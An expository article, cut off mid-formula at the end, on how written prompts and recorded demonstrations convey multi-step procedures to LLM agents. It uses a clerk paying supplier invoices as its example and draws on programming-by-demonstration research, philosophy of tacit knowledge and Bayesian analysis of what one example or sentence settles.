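# Specifying multi-step procedures for LLM agents: demonstrations, written prompts and the decisions each leaves out

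## What it means to show or tell an agent a procedure

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to text. An LLM agent is such a model with access to software, such as a web browser or an accounting system, which it uses to carry out a task step by step. A person can ask an agent for only a result, but often the method matters too, because the work has rules or the person has a settled way of doing it. The person then has to convey a procedure, which is an ordered set of steps and the conditions that decide which step comes next. They can describe it in words or record themselves performing the task.

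A specification is whatever a person gives an agent to convey a procedure. A written prompt is a specification in natural language, from one sentence to a long manual. A demonstration is a person's performance of the task, and a recording is the stored trace of that performance, such as screen video, a log of clicks and keystrokes, or both. Either kind of specification can omit choices that the procedure depends on, which are called implicit decisions. A specification is underspecified if it can be read in several ways that lead to different behaviour, at least one of which the person would not want.

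### One job, described and recorded

Consider a clerk who pays a small company's supplier invoices in order of due date, earliest first. Before each payment, the clerk compares the bank details on the invoice with those used for the last payment to that supplier, since a new account number can be a sign of fraud. The clerk sends invoices over 5,000 euros to a manager for approval and skips any supplier the company is in dispute with.

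To hand this job to an agent, the clerk might type:

> Please pay the open supplier invoices in the accounting system. Anything over 5,000 euros has to go to the manager first.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model receives a body of text, called its context, and generates the next action. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. Besides the clerk's two sentences, the context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, perhaps some examples, and the history of the task so far. The model has no other access to what the clerk wants. Where the prompt gives no instruction, the agent's behaviour depends on what it finds in the accounting system and on defaults the model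 acquired in training.

Anthropic lists vague guidance that "falsely assumes shared context" as a common fault of system prompts. The clerk's prompt has this fault, since a colleague in the same office would know which suppliers were in dispute. But writing everything down lengthens the context, and models recall information less accurately as the context grows. In the same guide, Anthropic also warns against brittle hard-coded logic and long lists of special cases.

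Now suppose that the clerk switches on a recorder and pays one ordinary invoice. The log might look like this:

```
 1. CLICK  "Open invoices"
 2. CLICK  column heading "Due date"
 3. CLICK  row 1 (Brandt Office Supplies, 1,840.00 EUR, due 12 March)
 4. CLICK  "Supplier record"
 5. CLICK  "Payment history"
 6. CLICK  top entry (14 February, 1,795.00 EUR)
 7. CLICK  "Back to invoice"
 8. CLICK  "Pay"
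 9. TYPE   payment reference "INV-20817"
10. CLICK  "Confirm"
```

| The clerk's decision | In the written prompt | In the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the earliest due first | Absent | In part: the clerk sorts by date and takes the top row, but no rule appears |
| Compare bank details with the last payment | Absent | In part: the clerk opens the last payment, but the comparison leaves no event |
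| Send invoices over 5,000 euros to a manager | Stated | Absent: this invoice is for 1,840 euros |
| Skip suppliers in dispute | Absent | Absent: this supplier is not in dispute |

Even with both the prompt and the recording, an agent would have no guidance on disputed suppliers. The table compares only one short prompt with one recording. A more careful prompt could state all four rules, and a recording of a larger invoice would include the step of going to the manager.

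### From a recording to an agent

The idea of instructing software by example predates LLMs. In programming by demonstration, a user performs a task in an ordinary application while another program records the actions and turns them into a reusable program. In *Programming by Example*, Halbert (1984) summed up the principle as "Do What I Did" and built a version for a simulated office desktop. The collection *Watch What I Do*, by Cypher, Halbert and colleagues (1993), covers 18 systems by Cypher's count. In his introduction to a later collection, *Your Wish is My Command*, Lieberman (2001) contrasted the approach with macros, which play back exactly the steps the user recorded and fail as soon as some detail of the context changes. A system that learns from demonstration has to generalise to situations that resemble the example without matching it, which Lieberman called the central problem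 of the field. He added that showing when to do something is as important as showing how.

Halbert had already identified much of the difficulty. For example, a user who wants to delete every BASIC program from a list of files looks down the list, selects A.BAS and A1.BAS, passes over LETTER.TXT and presses delete. The recording contains the two deletions but not the search, which took place in the user's head, and the reason for the choice remains, in Halbert's phrase, "a mystery to the system". A plain recording also captures only one sequence of steps, because the user follows a single path on any one occasion. To address these problems, Halbert's system attached a default description to each item the user had touched, and let the user correct the descriptions and add conditions and loops afterwards.

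Recent tools use a language model for much of this work. According to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026), OpenAI added a feature of that name to its Codex app on 18 June 2026. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported a similar one for Anthropic's Claude on 21 July. The products and the research systems differ in detail, but in each a recording passes through roughly the same stages before it reaches the agent.

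The recorder first captures events. Claude's recorder captures the screen, clicks, typing and, if the user leaves the microphone on, speech, for about ten minutes at most (Anthropic, *How to create custom skills*). The research system in *UI-Mate* (2026) stores a screenshot before and after every action. Some of its demonstrations are successful runs by a stronger agent rather than by a person. Filtering comes next, because raw traces are noisy. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), for example, drops clicks on empty background and keeps only finished text entries.

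The software then divides the trace into steps. In *UI-Mate*, a model that processes both images and text annotates the trace with the state of the screen, the user's apparent intent, the action, and how the user found its target. The system then groups the actions into subtasks, each with a short goal and a checkable criterion for completion. It grouped one demonstration of 323 actions in a game-making program into seven subtasks. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) uses fixed rules to group actions, such as starting a new group when the user moves to another page or region of the screen.

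The clerk's log would probably fall into three groups: finding the next invoice (steps 1 to 3), consulting the last payment (4 to 7) and paying (8 to 10). The software has to guess the label for the middle group, because the four clicks fit both "Check the bank details", which would be right, and "Check that the amount is in line with last month's". An agent working from the second label would pay a fraudster who asked for a plausible sum.

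The grouped steps then become a text or a workflow that an agent can execute. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on workflows in legacy software, uses a model to turn a single screen recording into a step-by-step prompt, without manual correction. The OpenAI and Anthropic tools produce a skill file, a reusable written procedure that an agent loads for relevant tasks. In Anthropic's documented format, the file begins with a name and a description of up to 200 characters. The model uses these to judge whether the skill applies, and reads the body only if it needs to.

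By the time an agent acts on a demonstration, a machine has often turned the record of a person's actions into a written prompt, which enters the context like any other text. *UI-Mate* presents it to the agent as a checklist of finished, current and upcoming subtasks, without screen coordinates, and the agent chooses each action by looking at the live screen. Its designers intend the demonstration as a guide. To keep the model from simply copying the next step, they trained it partly on examples in which the demonstration did not match the screen.

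OpenAI and Anthropic both advise users to supply more than a recording of their actions. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation recommends editing the skill after recording to add "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions and decision points. Anthropic suggests that users talk during the recording, for instance to explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. If a clerk said "I'm making sure the account number hasn't changed" at step 6, that would settle how to label the middle group.

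### Why a decision goes unstated

Gaps in a recording arise almost automatically. The recording logs no event when someone compares things by eye, and one performance covers only the conditions that held that day. Gaps in a written prompt come from its writer and can arise for four different reasons.

An experienced clerk may be unable to explain how to spot a suspicious invoice, except to say that some just look wrong. Knowledge that people use but do not or cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Giving the clerk more time to write the prompt would not improve it much. A recording of the clerk at work might help if the suspicion leads to some visible action.

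People can also leave out a decision because it doesn't come to mind. If no supplier is in dispute this week, the clerk may forget the rule about disputes while writing, yet state it immediately when a colleague asks. Routine makes this more likely, and Li and colleagues write of the "muscle memory" people have for everyday web tasks. Researchers who study experts use cognitive task analysis, a form of structured interviewing, to uncover the steps and decisions that experts omit when they describe their work.

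Other omissions are closer to deliberate. The clerk may not mention paying the invoices due earliest first because it seems obvious, part of what "pay the invoices" means. This works between colleagues because both know the job, but an agent may pay the invoices in whatever order the system lists them.

Sometimes the clerk has not yet made the decision. Suppose one supplier sends two invoices for 3,000 euros each on the same day, for the same order. Does the limit of 5,000 euros apply to each invoice or to the sum? If the case has never come up, the clerk may not have a rule for it, in which case no prompt, interview or recording can reveal one. Somebody has to decide when the case arises, so an agent has to stop and ask.

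All of these look the same on the page because the reader sees only that a line is missing. A study that only counts missing lines therefore cannot show whether a reminder, an interview, a recording or a well-timed question would have supplied them.

### The right result and the right procedure

Suppose the agent pays Brandt Office Supplies 1,840 euros, on time and to the correct account, without opening the payment history. The company's books look the same as if the clerk had made the payment. The agent has reached the right end state, but with lower procedural fidelity, which is how closely its steps and decisions match the intended procedure, whatever the end result.

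For many steps, the difference does not matter. The clerk does not care whether the agent sorts the list with a click or queries the database directly. The bank check does matter, because although it changes nothing on almost every invoice, it catches the rare one that carries a fraudster's account number. An agent that never made the check would still get full marks on a test that used ordinary invoices and scored only the books.

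Audit is a second case where the path matters, because an auditor needs to know the order of events. If the manager approves a 7,000-euro invoice the day after the agent has paid it, the balance is correct and an approval is on file, but the control has failed. Preferences are a less dramatic but probably more common case. The order of payment makes no difference by the evening if the company has plenty of cash, but it determines which suppliers wait when cash is short. Li and colleagues give the example of a traveller who prefers direct flights to the cheapest ones, and argue that current agents prioritise completing the task over following the user's preferred path. The rule about disputes is easier to test than the others, because a breach leaves a payment in the end state that should not exist.

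Researchers can measure separately whether an agent followed a procedure and whether it got the right result. *PADME* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converts written procedures into graphs with explicit decision points, then compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence. It reports the number of correct steps before the first mismatch, that number as a share of the whole sequence, whether the entire sequence matches exactly, and a separate final score, which in its simulated science experiments records whether the agent completed the task. In the invoice example, an agent that performed steps 1 to 3 and then jumped to step 8 would have three correct steps out of ten, or 0.3, and no exact match, even though the payment was right.

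Exact matching penalises an agent for any deviation, even a harmless one. In the science experiments, more than one sequence of actions completes the task, so Garg and colleagues compare key checkpoints instead of every action.

Other studies score only the outcome. Xing and colleagues gave a model logs of clicks and keystrokes for editing slides, had it make the changes through Google's programming interface, and checked whether the resulting presentation met the criteria. The agent could not have reproduced the recorded clicks, so a pass means that the finished slides met the criteria. The benchmark in *UI-Mate* measures functional outcomes so that an agent does not have to imitate a reference run. *LegacyWorld* separates the method from the correct result within the specification. The recording supplies the method, and a separate task contract defines the correct final state. The contract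 is the same whether an expert or a model wrote the steps.

Scoring outcomes is a reasonable way to test general competence, and the tester doesn't have to list every acceptable route. But it doesn't show whether an agent would follow the clerk's rules. To test that, a tester would have to plant an invoice with a changed account number, another for 7,000 euros and a third from a supplier in dispute, then check what the agent did with each and in what order.

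## Arguments that practical knowledge resists being written down

The clerk in the invoice example could have typed all four rules in perhaps five sentences. Several philosophers and social scientists have argued that something would still be missing, because doing a job well takes more than knowing facts about it. If they are right, even a careful writer could not close some of the gaps in a written prompt. But they disagree about what is missing, and some of their arguments apply better to riding a bicycle than to working in an accounting system.

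### Having a rule and being able to apply it

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Ryle (1945) argued against people whom he called intellectualists, who hold that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then acts on it. He imagined a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical tip. The bad player could recite them all and still play badly, because the right tip may not come to mind at the right moment, or the player may not see that it fits the position or know how to follow it.

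His main argument is a regress, which runs as follows for the clerk's check of the bank details:

1. Suppose the check is intelligent only because the clerk first considers a rule, such as "a changed account number can be a sign of fraud".
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. The clerk might think of an irrelevant rule, or of the right one after the money has gone.
3. So, by the same supposition, the clerk must first consider a second rule, about which rules to consider when paying an invoice.
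4. Considering the second rule well requires a third, and so on without end. The clerk could never begin.

Clerks do make such checks, so the supposition must be false. A second regress concerns the step from considering a rule to acting on it. People can apply a rule cleverly or stupidly, and a further rule about how to apply the first would need applying too. Ryle illustrated this with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see the connection, and more statements of the same kind don't help.

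The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out intellectualist replies. The first regress assumes that people can use what they know only by contemplating it. Carl Ginet objected in 1975 that people use their knowledge of how a door opens when they turn the knob and push, without putting that knowledge into words even in their heads. A weaker version assumes only that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Jason Stanley answered that using know-how should then require further know-how too, so Ryle's own position would face the same regress.

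Even if the regress argument fails to refute intellectualism, the chess example illustrates something that matters for prompts, which is that a rule is only useful to a reader who can apply it. To apply "anything over 5,000 euros has to go to the manager first", the reader has to find an amount and compare two numbers, which is easy for a current model. "Look out for suspicious invoices" depends far more on the reader's judgment, and adding sentences reduces that dependence but doesn't eliminate it.

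It may still be possible to write down the clerk's rules. Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions, and he considered written rules useful in "manuals for novices". He also observed that giving good advice is a different skill from acting well, because it requires the ability to abstract and to express oneself. A clerk who is excellent at paying invoices may therefore be bad at writing prompts that explain how to do it.

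### Clues that people use without noticing them

Another obstacle is that people sometimes cannot report what they are relying on. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong one, and still ride perfectly well. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) later gave the claim its best-known wording: "we can know more than we can tell".

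Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of the thing they attend to and subsidiary awareness of the details they rely on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on features that they could not list. Polanyi mentions that the British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses assembled a likeness, and that the picture was still only one clue among others. He thought that the two kinds of awareness exclude each other, so a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

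On Polanyi's account, the clerk who can only say that some invoices just look wrong is attending to the invoice as a whole and relying on details such as the logo, the greeting or an oddly round sum. A written prompt or a spoken commentary on a recording would omit those details. The recording itself would contain everything on the screen, but nothing would mark which parts mattered.

Polanyi's examples suggest that such an inability is not always permanent. In one experiment he cites, psychologists gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. The right ones were in plain view, though, and anyone who knew which to look for could notice them. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they had much less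 access to what they had learned. Polanyi also granted that motion studies, which break a physical skill into its elementary movements, can find things that the skilled person could not describe. But he insisted that such analyses are always incomplete, because a learner still has to find the knack of combining the movements.

The clerk's suspicion looks more like the syllable example than the twitch example. A colleague could prepare copies of an invoice that each change one detail, and note which ones the clerk rejects. This would give the prompt a list of clues the clerk had never put into words. The list might not capture how the clues combine, so a large set of invoices with the clerk's verdicts could be more useful than any description.

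### No rule or example fixes its own application

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a pupil who is told to start from 0 and keep adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1000 correctly, then writes 1004 and 1008, believing that this is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein asks what makes 1002 the right next step. The teacher meant 1002, but did not think of that particular step when giving the order. The examples up to 1000 fit the pupil's reading as well as the teacher's. Adding a second rule to explain the first would not help, because the pupil could misread that too. Wittgenstein compared a rule to a sign-post, since a stranger can't learn from the post alone whether to walk in the direction of its finger or in the opposite one. It then seems that any action could count as following the rule, on some interpretation.

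Wittgenstein thought that this conclusion rested on a misunderstanding. People mostly follow sign-posts without interpreting them, because they share a custom and have been trained in it. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would occur without it, not every one that someone could imagine. Philosophers still disagree about what the passage teaches, which Glüer and Wikforss (2009) call "far from settled" in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*.

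The clerk's limit of 5,000 euros is open in the same way. An invoice for 4,900 euros plus tax may be over or under the limit, depending on whether tax counts. The clerk could add that it does, but the rule would still not cover invoices in dollars. If everyone in the office reads the limit the same way, the sentence works there as written. An LLM is trained on text by people who use words like "over" and "invoice" in the customary way, so it is unlikely to go as badly wrong as the pupil. But that training did not cover this office's customs, so the clerk's sentence can still mislead it.

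Demonstrations have the same problem. The pupil had hundreds of correct examples to go on. The clerk's recording of one payment fits "pay the invoice that is due earliest", "pay invoices under 2,000 euros" and "pay suppliers the company has paid before". Polanyi said that teaching a word by pointing at an instance leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by intelligent effort. These arguments therefore give a reason to prefer a learner who can ask questions, but no reason to prefer a recording to a written prompt. Wittgenstein considered the complaint that a teacher who gives examples makes the pupil guess, and replied that a pupil who has several interpretations in mind can ask which is right, and the teacher should answer.

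He also asked what "the rule by which he proceeds" refers to. It could be the hypothesis that best fits what the person does, the rule they look up, or the one they give when asked. For the clerk, these correspond to a recording, the company manual and a written prompt, which may differ. The manual might set the limit at 5,000 euros while the clerk, to be safe, sends the manager anything over 4,500. An agent that receives all three has to know which one the clerk wants it to follow.

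### Plans and the situations they meet

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as resources for action rather than executing them as a computer executes a program. Her example is a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids from above and decides to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across to the right. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position, but once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current as it comes.

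Suchman also filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had given the system a plan for each job, and it inferred where users were in the plan from the few actions that changed the machine's state. It could not detect their talk, hesitation or reading of the instructions. When users misunderstood a step but happened to press a button that fitted the plan, the system continued without detecting the mistake. A log of clicks similarly records little of what a person is doing.

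In the invoice example, the first invoice from a new supplier is a problem because there is no earlier payment to compare the bank details with. The clerk would probably telephone the supplier, but neither the prompt nor the recording includes this. A macro that replayed the recording would fail at step 6, where it has to click on a payment that doesn't exist. An LLM agent that chooses each action after looking at the screen could do better, particularly if the prompt explained the purpose of the comparison.

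Suchman's argument is thus stronger against replaying a fixed sequence than against giving an agent a written procedure. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that programs that manipulate symbols can respond to circumstances as they arise, and LLM agents do this. But they may not adjust as the clerk would have wanted. For example, an agent that finds no earlier payment might skip the check.

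### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

In their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked. They began with the grammar of "She knows how to pay an invoice", which has the same form as "she knows where to find the invoice". The second sentence is about knowing a fact that answers a question. On their account, knowing how to pay an invoice is also knowing a fact, namely that a particular method is a way to pay one.

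The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an obvious objection with the example of someone who cannot swim. An instructor points to a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way to swim. The learner now knows this fact but would still drown. In a variant from *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick 2015), a good swimmer called Mary loses her memory of how to swim. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that she can swim in just that way. This is true, since her body hasn't changed, but she would drown too. The recording is about as accurate as a demonstration can be, yet watching it hasn't taught her to swim.

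Intellectualists usually answer that Mary knows the fact in the wrong way. To know how to swim, she would have to think of the method under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of representing a task that is tied to doing it. Critics find the notion obscure or circular, and Glick argues that it doesn't solve the problem. In 2015, Carlotta Pavese tried to make the notion precise by comparing it to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can execute and specifies how to combine them. Anyone who represents a task in that form can do it, because they can already do all the parts.

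This reply is much more convincing for invoices than for swimming. An agent can already open a record, read a field and compare two account numbers, so a text that breaks the job into these operations comes close to conveying the whole ability. It leaves out the clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong, which no one has yet broken down in this way.

The 2001 account remains "highly contested", according to Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021). The outcome matters less to someone writing a prompt than one might expect, because whether know-how consists of facts doesn't settle whether the clerk can write it down. Stanley and Williamson can be right even if the clerk can state the relevant fact only by performing the task and saying "like this". Ryle, who held the opposing view, allowed that the reasons behind a skill can be stated in principle.

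### How much of it can be elicited

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it goes unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, for instance because they keep it secret, don't realise the other person lacks it, or have never noticed they have it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Science may be able to describe it, but people cannot learn it from the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle in traffic, where the unwritten conventions differ from city to city. Collins thought people acquire it only by living among others who have it.

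Little of the clerk's job is somatic. An agent doesn't need to know how the clerk moves a mouse, and the closest thing to a bodily skill is the trained eye for a suspicious invoice. Most of what the clerk's prompt omits is relational: the order of payment, the comparison of bank details and the rule about disputes. Some decisions, such as what counts as a dispute, depend on collective knowledge. If a supplier has complained by telephone and the director regards the matter as closed, people in the office know what to do, though they may do something else next year. Collins doubted that computers could acquire this kind of knowledge, because they take no part in social life. LLMs have nonetheless learned a great deal of it from text, but mostly the conventions of society at large, since those of one small office seldom appear in training data.

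This suggests a strong case that most tacit knowledge is merely unstated. An expert who can't answer "how do you do it?" may only have been asked too broad a question. People often recognise a correct account that they could not have produced. Somebody taught the clerk this job, largely by talking. Structured interviews with surgeons recover many steps that the surgeons leave out when they simply describe an operation. Even the shock experiments involved clues that the subjects could see once they knew where to look.

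During elicitation, people also agree to plausible but false accounts of what they do. The cyclist with the wrong theory of balance would presumably defend it. An elicited rule therefore needs checking against behaviour, and recordings are good for this. If the clerk confirms that they always compare the bank details, the logs of fifty payments will show how often they opened the payment history.

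### What "tacit" means in recent work with LLMs

Two papers from 2026 aim to extract tacit knowledge for use with LLMs, and both deal mainly with the relational kind. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) worked on an agent that explains to bank managers why their sales staff miss targets. The tacit knowledge here is what they call attribution logic, the way experts connect a poor result to its causes. When asked how they know the cause, experts tend to answer "I just see the pattern". The method is to interview experts under four headings (results, the activities behind them, the resources available and the wider environment), draw up chains of causes and turn these into a system prompt of about 200 lines.

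The experts could often confirm a chain that they had been unable to produce themselves. One branch manager said it was exactly how he or she thought and added, "I just never wrote it down", which Polanyi's cyclist could not say. But only three experts took part, and no one compared the confirmed chains with how the experts diagnose real cases. Yu and Zhao also compared the agent with one that had only general instructions, using 20 questions of their own and a single rater. The number of headings covered per answer rose from 1.2 to 3.8 out of four. Since the new prompt tells the agent to go through the four headings, the increase shows that it followed the prompt, but not that its explanations matched the experts' own.

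Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, cite both Polanyi and Ryle and define tacit knowledge to include bodily skills such as force and timing. They had models turn three repair videos, including one on replacing a phone battery, into a knowledge graph, a structured record of steps, tools and parts. An ontology, a fixed list of allowed types of things and relations, constrained what the models could write. In a second pass, the models inferred what the steps presuppose and gave a reason and a confidence score for each addition. For comparison, experts had annotated more than 90 operations by hand.

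Lamazzi and colleagues scored only tools and parts, so they did not measure whether the method recovers force, timing or judgement. Working from transcripts, the models at first found between 57% and 81% of the tools, and after the second pass every model found more than 91%. In one case the narrator says to lay a bracket back in place but mentions no tool, and the model added the tweezers that the technician in the video is using. That detail is useful in a repair manual, but the technician could have said it aloud.

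The tweezers also came from the model's general knowledge of repairs, not from anything this technician had conveyed. The same method might well add a check of the bank details to the clerk's procedure, because accounts departments commonly make that check, but it would have no basis for adding the limit of 5,000 euros or the names of the suppliers in dispute.

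## What can and cannot be inferred from one recording or one instruction

An agent that receives a recording or a prompt has to work out which procedure the person had in mind, and usually several would fit. Probability theory has a standard way of describing this problem. For a demonstration, Bayes' rule reads:

P(rule | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | rule) × P(rule)

The left side is the probability of a rule after the agent has seen the demonstration. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the demonstration would be if the person were following that rule. The second term, the prior, is how plausible the rule was before the demonstration. The agent multiplies the two terms for every candidate rule, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The same formula works with a sentence in place of the demonstration.

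Suppose four invoices are open and the clerk pays the one from Brandt Office Supplies, which is at the top of the list, has the earliest due date and is for the largest sum. The agent considers four rules, each with a prior of 1/4: pay the top row, pay the earliest due, pay the largest sum, or pick at random. The clerk was certain to choose Brandt under each of the first three rules and had a 1/4 chance of choosing it under the last. Given the clerk's choice, the first three rules now have a probability of 4/13 each (31%) and random choice has 1/13 (8%). The demonstration makes random choice unlikely, but the other three rules remain equally likely unless their priors differ.

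The likelihood also depends on why the clerk recorded this invoice, since someone choosing an example to teach with will probably pick a more informative one than someone who records whatever comes next.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the agent is learning when an invoice needs the manager's sign-off, and has been told that this depends on at most three yes/no features: whether the sum is over 5,000 euros, whether the supplier is new, and whether the bank details have changed. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of invoice. A rule sets whether each kind needs sign-off, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

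In the recording, the clerk pays a small invoice without sign-off. The supplier is known and its details are unchanged. Half of the 256 rules would have required sign-off, so 128 fit the recording. Recording another kind of invoice halves that number, and after n kinds 2⁸⁻ⁿ rules remain. Four kinds leave 16 rules, and seven leave two. Fifty recordings of the same kind of invoice leave the same 128 rules as one.

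An agent with a stronger prior needs fewer recordings. If it assumes that at most one feature matters, it starts with only eight rules: sign-off is always needed, never needed, or, for each of the three features, needed only when that feature is present or only when it is absent. The first recording leaves four of these rules. If the clerk then sends the manager a 7,000-euro invoice from a known supplier with unchanged details, only "over 5,000 euros" remains, because the amount is the only feature that differs between the two invoices. If the second invoice had also come from a new supplier and shown changed bank details, three rules would have remained.

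But the assumption may be wrong. Suppose the office also requires sign-off whenever bank details change. Both recordings fit that policy, but the agent ruled it out at the start, so it would pay a fraudster's 1,000-euro invoice with complete confidence and without asking anyone.

### What one sentence settles

The instruction "An invoice needs the manager's sign-off if it is over 5,000 euros, and otherwise not" eliminates all but one of the 256 rules. A sentence can do this because it covers every kind of invoice, including kinds the office has never received, whereas a demonstration covers only one kind.

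The clerk's own sentence, "Anything over 5,000 euros has to go to the manager first", is weaker. Taken literally, it settles the four kinds of invoice over the limit and leaves the four below it open, so 16 rules still fit. Most readers would assume that the clerk would have mentioned any further conditions. The reliability of that assumption depends on how often clerks mention such conditions. Suppose that three offices in ten also require sign-off for changed bank details. If clerks in those offices mention the rule 80% of the time, the probability that this clerk's office has the rule, given that the clerk didn't mention it, is 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If they mention it only 30% of the time, the probability is 23%.

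Even the complete sentence leaves some questions unanswered, and the 256 rules don't cover them. It doesn't specify the order of the checks, so the agent might ask the manager to approve an invoice before noticing that the account number has changed. It also doesn't provide for exceptions, such as a tax bill that falls due while the manager is on holiday. Some cases remain borderline, such as the earlier one of 4,900 euros plus tax. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) found that people who instructed an agent in ordinary language often used unclear, ambiguous or vague concepts, especially when they stated conditions.

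### What a recording leaves out

A recording follows a single path, so it covers only one outcome of any condition. Halbert, in *SmallStar*, gives the example of an office that sends parcels by fourth-class mail, or by first class if they weigh less than a pound. A recording made with a heavy parcel contains nothing about first-class mail, and one made with a light parcel includes the change to first class but not the reason for it. Halbert let users add the condition afterwards. Some other systems required a complete demonstration of each path, which Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, consider laborious.

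Even on the recorded path, steps can be missing. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby describe a user who wants to show how to make text bold and italic. If the sample text is already bold, the user only applies italics, and the recording omits the bold step. Similarly, the clerk will not sort the invoices if they are already in date order. Decisions not to act are even harder to demonstrate. If the clerk skips a disputed supplier in the second row and pays the third, the log contains no event for the second row.

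A log of clicks also omits whatever the clerk only looks at. *Analyzing Variable Human Actions for Robotic Process Automation* (2022) describes a related weakness in the logs used to build software robots for clerical work. When people treat cases differently according to some hidden rule, the logs usually lack the data to identify it. Later, *A screenshot-based task mining framework*, by Martínez-Rojas, Jiménez-Ramírez and colleagues, added screenshots, and *Incorporating the User Attention in User Interface Logs* added eye tracking. For the clerk's bank check, a screenshot would preserve the account numbers and eye tracking could show that the clerk looked at both, but neither would show what the clerk would have done if the numbers had differed.

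One recording shows the order in which someone did the steps, but not whether that order is required. A clerk paying an invoice has to check the bank details before paying, but may open the supplier record before reading the invoice total only out of habit. If two correct recordings have the steps in different orders, the order is optional, at least in those cases, but even a hundred recordings in the same order don't prove that it is required.

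Some recorded steps are accidental, because people make mistakes and correct them, or select something for no purpose. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits from examples. It avoids part of this problem by comparing the document before and after each action. If a user overshoots with the cursor and comes back, only the final position counts. A similar filter could do harm if applied to the clerk's log. Opening the payment history and returning to the invoice changes nothing in the accounts, so a program that kept only lasting changes would delete the bank check.

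### Which invoice did the clerk mean?

To repeat a person's click later, a system needs a description of the target. Researchers call the choice of description the data description problem. *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a user who taps a restaurant in a list of search results. The user may have wanted Charlie Palmer Steak in particular, the second result, the closest restaurant in Midtown East or the cheapest steakhouse. All four descriptions fit the tap, but each may match a different restaurant in tomorrow's list.

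More examples don't always clarify what the user wants. The user in Halbert's earlier example, who deletes A.BAS and A1.BAS but not LETTER.TXT, may want to delete all files ending in .BAS, all files beginning with A, or only files that meet both conditions. Recording the two deletions as separate examples leaves the same three possibilities.

In the recording, the clerk sorts by due date just before clicking row 1, which makes it less likely that the clerk chose Brandt's invoice because it had the largest sum. But after sorting, the invoice with the earliest due date is always in the top row, so more recordings made this way can't show whether the clerk was choosing by position or by date. The difference matters if the agent replays the clicks, because in many programs, clicking the heading of a column already in ascending order reverses it. If the list was already sorted, an agent that clicked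 "Due date" and took the top row would pay the invoice due last.

A system that chooses a description automatically has to rank the possible descriptions. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby list six descriptions for the width of a pillar that a user draws to complete an arch, including "40 pixels", "a third of its height" and "the width of the first pillar". Their sample heuristics favour simple ratios within a single object, so they select "a third of its height". Many people would probably guess that the user wanted the pillars to match.

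### Keeping every rule that fits

A learner can keep every candidate description that fits the examples so far, and discard those that a new example contradicts, instead of committing to one straight away. The candidates that fit form a version space, as the 128 sign-off rules do.

SMARTedit maintains one for each step of an edit. When a user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6, "move to the next line" and "move to the start of line 6" both fit, while "move to line 7" doesn't. If the user makes the same move from line 6 to line 7 in the next example, only "move to the next line" survives. To handle a new case before a single rule remains, the program applies every surviving rule and collects the results. In symbols, for a version space V and an input i:

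exec_V(i) = {o : f(i) = o for some rule f in V}

If this set contains one result, the program can act without determining which rule is right. If it contains several, SMARTedit shows them to the user in order of probability.

Version spaces can become very large. If each of the ten steps in the clerk's log had three possible descriptions, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible procedures. Lau and colleagues devised an algebra that builds large spaces from small ones, for example by joining the space for one step to the space for the next. If the program can evaluate each step separately, it has to store only the 30 descriptions.

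This saves memory, but doesn't reduce the number of examples the learner needs. Lau and colleagues cite a result from learning theory about randomly drawn examples. With |H| possible rules, a learner needs more than

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

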